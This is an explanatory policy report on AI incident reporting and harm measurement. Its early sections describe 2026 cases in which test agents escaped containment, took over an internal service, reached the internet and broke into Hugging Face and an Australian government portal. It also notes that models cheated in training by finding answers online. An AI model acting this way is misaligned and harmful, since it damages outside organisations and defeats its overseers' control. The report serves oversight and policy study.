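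The visa forms and the police tip fall even further below the thresholds, since neither caused any of the listed harms. If officers had acted on the tip and injured somebody, Anthropic might have had to report it in California as a loss of control. The duty to report the same mistake by the same model would therefore have depended on how the police responded.

### Control incidents and the American response

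On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI centre tests models; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The document defines incidents by what the agent did, not how much harm followed.

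A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The official documents use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of AI because an executive order directs agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

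The OECD uses "near miss" differently, to mean an event that could have caused harm but did not. The visa applications were near misses in the OECD's sense and control incidents in the American one. An agent that searched for a way onto the internet and failed would be a control near miss. American officials who received reports of both control incidents and control near misses would therefore learn about problems earlier than officials who counted only harm.

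The table applies three sets of rules to the 2026 events. Apart from California's position on Hugging Face, the answers follow from the definitions and are not official decisions.

| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident under the EU AI Act? | Control incident under US guidance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Disputed | Yes |
| Services Australia | No | Probably not | Yes |
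| Visa forms | No | No | Yes |
| False police tip | No | No | Yes |
| AISI test runs | No | No | Yes |

The American definition concerns limits that the operator imposed, but the barrier that the agent got around in the Australian breach belonged to Services Australia. OpenAI had presumably never written a rule against breaking into that portal. The breach still qualifies because the definition also covers "implicit" policies, and an instruction to research medical spending plainly doesn't include hacking.

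An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a criminal hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not mainly a control incident. The distinction helps investigators because an attack and an agent that breaks its limits unprompted need different remedies. But the victim may be unable to tell which one occurred, and at first the developer may not know either.

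The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should give agents only the access they need, assume that agents will often find weaknesses in the controls, and start a run only once senior leaders accept the risk. After an incident, developers should check that monitoring and containment work before restarting agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the reporting stage, in which companies are asked to share details of control incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA, and with the public as early as feasible.

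An executive writing in TechRadar objects that the guidance addresses the companies that run agents and offers little to the agents' victims. None of the organisations affected in 2026 was training or testing an agent at the time. A victim like Hugging Face needs to know whom to call when an unknown agent appears in its systems, and needs records that the agent cannot alter.

The White House has taken a firmer line than the three agencies. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. At its first formal meeting, the day before the agencies published their practices, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official,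 in charge of designing a reporting process. He was still working on it in early November, and the White House does not appear to have published one since. The agencies' procedure is detailed, but American companies are not obliged to follow it.

NIST also plans to revise its general handbook on computer security incidents to cover AI, including harm from malfunctions and misuse, according to ExecutiveGov. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber and AI incidents but have no power to regulate.

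### What Australia decided

The Australian government ordered a rapid review after the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 recommendations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said they included requiring AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Misaligned behaviour can occur without harming anyone, so such a law could cover events that SB 53 leaves out.

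The review proposed six duties for AI companies. They would have to:

- maintain safety controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government promptly of incidents;
- allow independent assessments of their models;
- publish their safety frameworks;
- respond when standards and rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that did not take reasonable measures to stop its model from causing harm.

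None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, several of the accepted recommendations, including the duty to report, commit the government only to considering a measure. Albanese's public statements go further than that. Industry seems unlikely to resist much, since OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents.

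Australia also needs a better way to receive reports. Services Australia rated the breach as low in impact, which fairly described the damage, and officials spent the first days checking and fixing the vulnerability. Nobody there had reason to ask whether an AI agent acting on its own mattered beyond the damage it caused. National standards due by the end of 2026 will specify how companies should notify the government.

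### The argument for reporting near misses

An agent that breaks out of a test and does no harm may have failed in the same way as one that causes a disaster. The outcome can depend on luck, the agent's goal or an alert victim. Serious accidents are rare, so a government that learns only from them will learn slowly. Near misses should be more common, and Hoefer argues that collecting them can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

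The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in support this argument. A technical report by OpenAI sets out the sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity on the research network. Staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** after a second alert, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline and added protections.
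- **7 July:** cyber tests resumed.
- **8 July:** agents reached the public internet again, and they broke into Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Under the American definitions, the 5 July discovery was already a control incident.

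A duty to report the earlier incident would probably not have prevented the break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline would have run out on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. California's 15-day deadline would have run out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even a report on the first day would have helped only if an official had understood it and persuaded OpenAI not to resume testing. The practice most likely to have stopped the attack is asking developers to confirm that containment works before they restart.

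Other developers had more to gain from early reports. Gemini's intrusions happened in May, according to TechRadar, and AISI ran its tests in July. Each laboratory learned much the same lesson separately, but a confidential warning that test agents were attacking real organisations might have led AISI to restrict internet access sooner.

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for American states and the EU:

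1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some penalties.
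7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The 2026 cases particularly support the recommendations on tracing, records and investigations. Hugging Face did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it. With a reliable identifier, it could have known at once. Records matter because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

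METR and Redwood's inquiry covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope, so it left out most of the early warnings. An independent investigation would address this limit. METR has since argued for deeper investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The EU does not require an outside investigation of this kind, although a developer that has signed the Code must analyse the root cause itself.

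### The aviation model

The United States has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake on the same approach. They told United, which warned its pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

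The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts can call the people who file reports for more details before removing anything that would identify them. The analysts then look for patterns and send out alerts. The aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

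The system shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if a neutral body receives the reports and they risk little by being honest. It does not measure how common mistakes are, because people choose whether to report. A rise in reports about one runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report problems there. Near-miss reports about AI agents would have the same weakness, so they would be useful for finding problems but a poor basis for calculating a rate of harm.

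Some features of aviation reporting don't carry over easily to AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same approaches, so removing a name can hide who wrote a report. Very few companies could have reported a thousand agents escaping from a cyber test, and a reader could probably guess which one it was. An individual pilot mainly fears losing a licence, whereas an AI company has to consider shareholders, competitors and possible lawsuits. The closest equivalent to the pilot may be the engineer who reads an agent's logs, so an AI scheme could accept reports directly from engineers.

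### Volume, thresholds and secrets

Near misses could overwhelm officials even more easily than serious incidents, since OpenAI alone had billions of runs to search for misbehaviour. Aviation analysts handle roughly 100,000 reports a year, but the field has had half a century to train them. An AI regulator could ask for individual reports only when an agent got outside its intended environment, and for regular totals of other near misses. The totals would also be more useful than individual reports for following trends, if companies included the number of runs.

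Vague definitions are a harder problem. The American guidance depends on judgements about what is "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable", so two careful companies could report very different numbers of near misses for identical behaviour. OpenAI writes in its technical report that its models often cheat during training by finding answers on public websites. But finding an unexpected shortcut can also be what a developer wants an agent to do. Reporting every shortcut would overwhelm officials with trivial cases, while a company that reported none could claim that all of them were harmless.

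The rule would be easier to apply if it used observable boundaries, because a company can usually establish whether an agent used somebody else's password, contacted an outside person or disabled a monitor without deciding what the agent was trying to do. Eurasia Review's article proposes a short standard record that would list the agent's task and tools, the action that went beyond them, how the company discovered and contained it, any effect on others, and the conditions under which work resumed. The record would keep observed behaviour separate from theories about the agent's intentions.

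Companies also worry that a full account of an escape may reveal unreleased models, commercially valuable training methods or weaknesses that a criminal could exploit. Eurasia Review suggests confidential technical reports for regulators and affected organisations, with public summaries of what happened and what changed. This protects secrets fairly well but leaves outside researchers dependent on the regulator's judgement. Smaller laboratories may also struggle to pay for protected logs and outside reviewers. Common templates and shared testing facilities would lower these costs.

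### When a candid report becomes evidence

The most useful incident report explains what failed, when staff found out and which safeguards they had neglected. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's own technical report, published in August, had described the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and conceded that early signals could have triggered a quicker response. California officials said the company had no duty to report the event under SB 53. Whether or not the state uses the technical report, other companies' lawyers will notice that the suit followed a detailed public account of missed warnings. A company in the same position next year could reasonably conclude that it should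 put less in writing.

Safe harbours are meant to reverse that incentive. A regulator could promise not to fine a company for an unintended incident if the company reported it quickly, preserved the evidence and fixed the cause. The promise would not cover concealment, recklessness or serious harm, much as aviation's protections exclude accidents and crimes. GovAI proposes a pilot, which makes sense because nobody yet knows how far this protection would change what AI companies disclose.

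A regulator can waive only its own penalties, so a safe harbour in California would not bind the European Commission or stop Hugging Face from suing for damages. Wider protection would need a law that bars the report from being used as evidence in court. Such a law could still let plaintiffs prove the same facts from logs and witnesses, so that a company could not avoid liability by reporting first. Victims might still object that they could not use the best explanation of what happened to them as evidence.

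If a safe harbour protects only companies that report an incident within a few days of discovering it, a company that searches its old records risks creating a series of deadlines that it could avoid by not looking. The Australian breach came to light only because OpenAI went back through its records. A safe harbour should therefore cover old incidents that a company finds through its own review, and a separate duty to monitor agents would deal with companies that choose not to search their records.

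Australia may be the first country to try this. Its government expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, according to HeadTopics, but has not yet set the deadline.

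## Working out whether a harm is growing

Press databases, compulsory reports and near-miss schemes all produce counts, and most counts of AI harm are rising. A count can rise because AI systems cause more harm per use, because people use them more, or because people report more of the harm. Officials need to tell these causes apart because each needs a different response.

### Three explanations for one number

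The number of reports in a year is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

The first row of invented figures below is a year in which a chatbot led to 100 reports. Each other row is a possible second year with 300 reports.

| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Share reported | Actual harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
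| More use | 30 million | 100 | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| More harm per use | 10 million | 300 | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 100 | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
| Safer, but much more use | 60 million | 50 | 10% | 3,000 | 300 |

If only reporting has increased, a minister who restricts the chatbot is reacting to a problem that has not grown. In the last row, each conversation is half as dangerous as before, but total harm has tripled.

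Analysts rarely know what share of harms people report. They can still measure a trend if that share stays the same, because a rise from 100 to 300 reports then means that harm has tripled, whether people report 10% of cases or 1%. The comparison fails when the share changes, for example because a lawsuit prompts journalists to look for similar cases. Google search data can help analysts spot such surges in attention.

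### Asking a question with a countable answer

Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that they relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, which made it hard to tell whether a type of incident was becoming more common. The researchers developed a method that uses only public data and takes an analyst one to two hours per question.

The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" In the researchers' main example, about chatbots and self-harm, the parts are:

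- **Subject:** conversations between people in the United States and AI chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages the thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answer. This question counts conversations, so one person who talks to a chatbot about suicide in 50 conversations counts 50 times. It also counts what the chatbot wrote, whether or not the person later came to harm. A question about teenagers who died by suicide would be closer to what worries parents, but very few recorded cases would fit it, and nobody publishes the exposure data to compare them with.

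The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for each of the two periods. The method ranks the evidence in four tiers.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative record | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census data and a survey of how many people receive scam calls |
| 3 | A range suggested by experts | Used when no public figures support even a rough estimate |
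| 4 | No estimate | The experts' range exceeds a factor of 100, or they cannot agree |

The result is only as reliable as the weakest estimate behind it. Incident databases give only a minimum estimate. The researchers use a language model to find the matching entries. In a small check, the model agreed with human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another, but the researchers ran only one model, once.

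Mengesha and colleagues call the fourth tier "principled abstention" and treat it as a finding, because it identifies the data a government lacks. For example, they could not judge whether the problem of wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition was getting worse. Only a few American cases a year are known, while seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023. Nobody has an inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of them. An estimate of wrongful arrests could therefore fall almost anywhere between these extremes.

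### Four trajectories

If the estimates are good enough, the analyst divides harm by exposure to get the harm rate for each period. The analyst then assigns one of four labels based on which way the harm rate and exposure are moving.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, so keep watching | Escalating: investigate urgently |
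| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue current measures | Concentrating: protect the smaller group still at risk |

The case is "unclassifiable" if the analyst cannot establish one of the trends or if either has changed by less than about 5%.

Self-driving cars are the easiest case because federal rules require companies to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 reports per million miles to 5.4. The harm is labelled "mitigating" because the rate fell, even though the number of reports almost doubled.

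The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate, scaled up from Waymo's total using the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the uncertainty about mileage doesn't change the conclusion.

The labels describe only a harm's direction, so a "receding" harm may still injure more people than an "escalating" one that has only just appeared. The researchers also warn that officials could use "receding" or "unclassifiable" as an excuse to do nothing, even though a harm may be receding because of a policy worth keeping, or unclassifiable because of missing data worth collecting.

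### Chatbots and self-harm

The chatbot case relies on much weaker evidence. The table shows the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users seek support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

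The harm rate fell to about 0.56 of its previous level (1.7 divided by 3, a ratio the paper prints upside down), so the label is "mitigating". But on these figures there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024, so a health ministry planning crisis services would have to prepare for more cases.

News-based counts give a very different impression. The matching entries in the AI Incident Database covered two cases for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025. Taken at face value, those figures would mean that the harm had grown five-thousandfold.

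The estimates depend heavily on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot every week, 0.15% would be 150,000 people a week, or a total of 7.8 million over a year, counting people again for each week they have such a conversation.

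Extending that percentage to every American chatbot conversation in two full years requires several assumptions:

- **Other chatbots resemble ChatGPT.** People may confide more in companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, than in a general assistant.
- **Americans resemble users elsewhere.** OpenAI did not publish separate figures by country.
- **The percentage held throughout 2024 and 2025.** OpenAI described it as an initial estimate of current traffic and warned that it could change materially.
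- **Users can stand in for conversations.** One person may have several such conversations in a week, and somebody who shows signs of suicidal intent is not always seeking support.
- **OpenAI's detection is accurate.** For rare events, even a good detector can produce many false alarms. If 0.10% of users truly showed these signs and the detector wrongly flagged another 0.05%, a third of the flagged users would be false alarms.

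These assumptions affect the number of conversations more than the harm rate. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of responses that fell short in OpenAI's evaluations, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share again. If the true exposure in 2025 were 6 million instead of 12 million, the estimated harm would also halve and the rate would still be 0.33. The apparent improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

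That assessment doesn't measure ordinary conversations well, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI stated that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", and the failure rate in ordinary conversations is probably well below 0.60 or 0.33. A response also counts as undesired if it falls short of OpenAI's detailed guidelines, a broader test than whether it fails to discourage suicide. The clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

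OpenAI announced its improved model in late October 2025, so a failure rate measured on that model applies only to the last part of the year. Using it for all of 2025 would make the year look safer than it was.

There is still reason to think the harm rate fell. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in undesired responses about suicide and self-harm in real traffic, and clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one. But both figures come from the company and concern one chatbot, so they are weak evidence about companion apps, which feature in some of the most serious allegations.

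The researchers also calculated how strongly the data support the label. An analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on 4 million conversations, for example, means a 95% chance that the true number is between 2 million and 8 million. A computer then draws many random combinations of the four values and assigns each combination to a trajectory. The published weight for "mitigating" is 58.6%, which looks only slightly better than even odds.

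The weight is low because the method adjusts it after the simulation. For each trend, the method subtracts the share of draws that point one way from the share that point the other, and uses the differences to limit the total weight of the four labels. The published figure is consistent with a simulation in which about 82% of draws showed a falling harm rate, 14% showed a rising one, and nearly all showed rising exposure. The four labels then share a total weight of 68%, the difference between 82% and 14%. "Mitigating" receives its proportional part of that, about 58%, and the weight left over, roughly a third of the total, goes to "unclassifiable". So 58.6% is not the probability that the harm rate fell, which would be about 82% if the inputs were sound.

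Even 82% is a poor measure of the uncertainty. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated one from the other, so it includes errors in exposure that could not affect the rate. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's failure share describes real conversations, and the simulation accounts for this only through an uncertainty factor that the analyst chooses. The paper's discussion section calls the case "escalating", apparently a leftover from an earlier calculation, which shows how easily the label can change.

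Better data would have to come from the companies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported 50% better performance on internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no new estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. Extending the calculation to 2026 therefore requires assuming that the 0.15% still holds. To replace most of the assumptions with measurements, a regulator could ask every large chatbot company for the number of such conversations each quarter and have independent clinicians grade a random sample.

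### Stages borrowed from epidemiology

Comparing two years can miss a sudden change in the middle of one. Abraham and colleagues instead follow a harm month by month and place it in one of six stages, much as health agencies did during the Covid-19 pandemic when case counts were incomplete:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case, which doesn't prove that none has happened.
2. **Rare occurrence:** cases appear now and then.
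3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** cases grow faster than use of the technology.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** cases settle at a high level, and controls have not reduced them.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** cases continue at a lower rate and with less severe effects.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** controls keep cases uncommon.

A harm can move back to an earlier stage, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The stages are meant to guide spending, so officials might only monitor a rare harm but investigate one that is growing quickly.

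The researchers applied the model to 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. They first adjusted the counts for three distortions:

- **Reporting delay.** Recent incidents may not have reached the database yet, so the researchers increased the counts for the last four months, by up to five times for the latest one.
- **Exposure.** They added up the GitHub stars of eight open-source tools for faking faces or voices, and halved the weight of each star every two years as the tools aged.
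- **Media attention.** They used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how much publicity affected reporting.

They then compared the actual number of incidents each month with the number expected from a statistical model, and used an algorithm to search for dates when the gap shifted to a new level. The main result was a break in March 2022. For the five years before that, incidents were mostly below the expected level, at about 0.2 to 0.3 a month. For the next 43 months, they averaged 6.5 a month and stayed above the expected level. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the model seemed to have found the change a year earlier.

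The estimated date of the break depends on how the analysis is set up. Changing how quickly old stars lost weight moved it to February 2022, and repeating the original two-year setting in the same test put it in September 2021. In a more detailed version of the analysis, the only clearly elevated period began in January 2023. The explanation for the date is also doubtful. The paper links the break to the release of tools such as Roop, a face-swapping program, but its own appendix says Roop triggered a viral explosion in 2023, after the estimated break.

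The stage is uncertain too. Under the full six-stage rules, deepfakes since March 2022 are "endemic and mitigated". For their main result, the researchers used three simplified stages, under which the same months are "endemic and unmitigated". They preferred the second label because nobody had shown that any measure reduced deepfake risk overall. This is a reasonable judgement, but it isn't a finding from the data, and a minister would probably respond quite differently to the two labels.

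The measure of exposure is the weakest part of the analysis. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the series. The adjusted risk was still close to its long-run average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues say it is an open question whether the risk per use had really fallen. GitHub stars don't cover commercial apps and websites, which need no programming skill, and giving a star takes almost no effort. If the index grew faster than actual use, a worsening problem would look stable.

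The statistical model also includes a curve for growth over time, so steady acceleration is counted as part of the expected level and the "excess" shows only departures from that curve. The method is therefore better at finding sudden jumps than at measuring long-term growth, which is often what a government wants to know.

The researchers then compared the three months before each of 22 policy measures with the three months after. The clearest improvement followed a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020, and they concluded that action by individual platforms can work where broad laws and declarations do not. The data can't support that conclusion, because at about 0.3 incidents a month, a three-month period would usually contain one incident or none. A single news story could therefore create or erase an apparent improvement.

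In nearly every setting, deepfake incidents were rare until about 2022 and much more common afterwards, a pattern already visible in the raw counts. Forecasts were far less consistent, with three models predicting between 2.6 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The paper presents its calculations as evidence for human experts to weigh, which is sensible because the stage depends on choices that the data do not settle.

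### How medicines regulators manage without a denominator

Medicines regulators have the same problem with exposure. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to databases such as the US Food and Drug Administration's FAERS and the World Health Organization's VigiBase, both described in *SurVigilance* (2025). *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that these databases cannot give the true rate of a side effect because nobody knows how many patients took each medicine, and people report only a fraction of cases.

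Regulators get around this by checking whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one medicine, compared with reports about other medicines. The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which the table below illustrates with invented numbers.

| | Liver injury | All other side effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine X | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
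| All other medicines | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Liver injury accounts for 4% of the reports about medicine X and 1% of the reports about other medicines, so the PRR is 4. A PRR of 1 would mean that liver injury made up the same share of reports in both groups. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) instead divides medicine X's share of liver-injury reports by its share of all other reports, which also gives about 4 here.

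Sales mostly cancel out of this calculation. If twice as many people take medicine X and reports of every kind double, reports of liver injury rise from 40 to 80 and total reports from 1,000 to 2,000, but the PRR stays at 4.

Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. *A Review of Statistical Methods* gives it an approximate 95% confidence interval, which in this example runs from about 2.9 to 5.5. With four liver injuries among 100 reports, the PRR would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 1.5 to 10.5. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) gives an extreme case using a similar measure, observed reports divided by expected reports. One report where 0.001 were expected and 100 reports where 0.1 were expected both give a ratio of 1,000, but only the second is good evidence of a problem.

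Checking many combinations of medicines and side effects also produces false alarms. A regulator that checks 200 medicines for 100 side effects makes 20,000 comparisons. If 2.5% of them look suspicious by chance, the regulator has 500 false signals to examine. A high PRR is a reason for specialists to read the individual reports, but it doesn't prove that the medicine caused the injury.

The method also has weaknesses. If a medicine made every side effect twice as common, the proportions would not change and no signal would appear. Publicity can create a signal where there is no new danger, a problem known as notoriety bias. If news coverage prompted 40 more reports of liver injuries, the PRR for medicine X would rise from 4 to about 7.7 even if the number of injuries had not changed.

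AI regulators could use the same table, with chatbots in place of medicines and types of harm in place of side effects. For example, if self-harm made up 10% of the complaints about one companion app but 1% of those about other chatbots, regulators would have reason to look more closely at the app, even without knowing how many people used it.

No AI incident collection yet has suitable data for a table of incidents by system and harm. The AI Incident Database has only about 1,600 incidents spread over many systems and harms, so most cells would contain zero or one. The OECD's common reporting framework makes the name of the AI system optional, and officials cannot fill in the rows without it. Reporting laws that cover only severe events would leave out the ordinary complaints needed for comparison.

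AI products also change more than medicines do, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the product's name. Reports would need to record the version, or at least the exact date. Otherwise the ratio would combine reports about a faulty version with reports about its successor. Publicity would be a particular problem, since a lawsuit against one chatbot company could easily make its users more likely to report the same harm.

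### Why deliberate misuse defeats these methods

Criminals try to hide what these methods need to measure. Mengesha and colleagues examined two kinds of deliberate misuse, cyberattacks on large financial companies and deepfake investment scams, and could not classify either one.

Estimates of how many Americans lost money to deepfake investment scams in 2025 vary enormously with the way of counting.

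| Basis for the estimate | Victims in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 23 to 970,166 |
| Investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mention AI | About 4,400 |
| Complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media | About 62,000 |
| The same scam, adjusted for victims who never complain | About 1.24 million |

The FBI's figure of 4,400 is probably too low because victims often cannot tell that a face or voice was fake. The 62,000 is probably too high as a count of AI scam complaints, since it includes every case of that type, whether or not the criminals used AI. The last row assumes that only about 5% of victims complain to an official body, based on surveys of general consumer fraud from 2005 to 2017. A trend is also hard to establish, because the FBI first published a section on AI in its 2025 report. Total investment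 fraud complaints rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but the data do not show how much of the increase involved AI.

Exposure is even harder to measure. For a scam, it would mean the total number of attempts, including messages that people ignored or a filter deleted, and criminals do not report how many attempts they make. Security companies report that various kinds of deepfake attack have increased by between 300% and 1,300%, but their figures cover different places and periods, and the companies sell protection against these attacks.

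The choice of exposure measure can also reverse the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues guess that scam attempts are growing faster than losses, so measuring exposure by attempts would make the trend "mitigating". If exposure is instead the number of Americans online, which they put at about 249 million and roughly stable, harm per person would be rising, because fraud complaints rose by half. Both calculations can be correct, since the first suggests that people are getting better at recognising scams and the second that the average person is more likely to lose money to one. A consumer protection agency would probably care more about the second.

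Scammers, unlike accidents, respond to defences. If banks block one type of fraudulent payment, criminals may move to another, so a falling rate for the first type could mean only that the harm has moved. AI also lets scammers send far more attempts at little cost, which may lower their success rate without making the public safer.

The cyberattack case has the same problems. Figures from the telecoms company Verizon show that confirmed data breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 between the two years studied, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. For most of the breaches in the sector, the size of the company was unknown, and the organisations that supply Verizon's data change each year. Nobody recorded which attacks used AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now do, which is plausible but turns a question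 about AI into one about cyberattacks in general.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that government authorities may already hold enough data to classify such cases, because financial companies must disclose breaches to them directly. To measure attempts as well, authorities would need figures from the organisations that block them, such as banks, phone networks and email providers. Those figures would still exclude undetected attacks.

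## Harms that never appear as incidents

A scam that nobody reports still has a victim who lost money on a particular day, so a better reporting system could in principle find it. Other harms involve no specific event. Suppose a firm that usually hires ten junior accountants a year buys AI software and hires eight. If 50 people apply, 42 are rejected, and nobody can say which two of them would otherwise have been hired. If a thousand firms do the same, they hire 2,000 fewer junior accountants a year, and there is still no incident to report.

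Shifts in opinion and dependence on chatbots are just as hard to see. A voter who gets slanted answers about taxes from a chatbot may change her mind a little over several months and believe she did so on her own. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may feel better after each conversation and still be lonelier after a year. Researchers can detect these harms only by comparing many people with similar people who had less contact with AI.

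Governments have four main sources for such comparisons:

- **Surveys** put the same questions to a sample of people or firms at regular intervals. They can cover a whole country, but they contain few people from any small group, and people cannot report a cause they never noticed.
- **Linked administrative records** join files that already exist, such as hiring declarations and payrolls. They can cover millions of workers, but rarely record whether anyone used AI.
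- **Experiments** assign people at random to use an AI system or not. This is the best way to establish a cause.
- **Usage data** from AI companies show how many people use a system, and for what.

### Three studies of young people's jobs

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists in several countries have studied whether AI is reducing employment among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records from ADP, which processes payroll for employers. The Banque de France, France's central bank, and the business school HEC Paris linked official records of hires and departures with a survey of firms, according to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*. Statistics Canada used its labour force survey, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth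 hiring decline*.

All three teams ranked occupations by "AI exposure", meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with, and compared young people in more and less exposed jobs.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payrolls covering 3.5–5 million full-time employees a month | Hiring records, linked to a survey of about 6,000 firms | Labour force survey |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
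| Quantity measured | Number of people employed | New permanent contracts | Hiring rate |
| Period | November 2022 to June 2026 | November 2022 to March 2026 | Six months before November 2022 and six months before August 2026 |
| Exposure measure | GPT-4's ratings of job tasks | An AI model's ratings of job skills | Potential exposure, and whether AI would assist or replace the worker |
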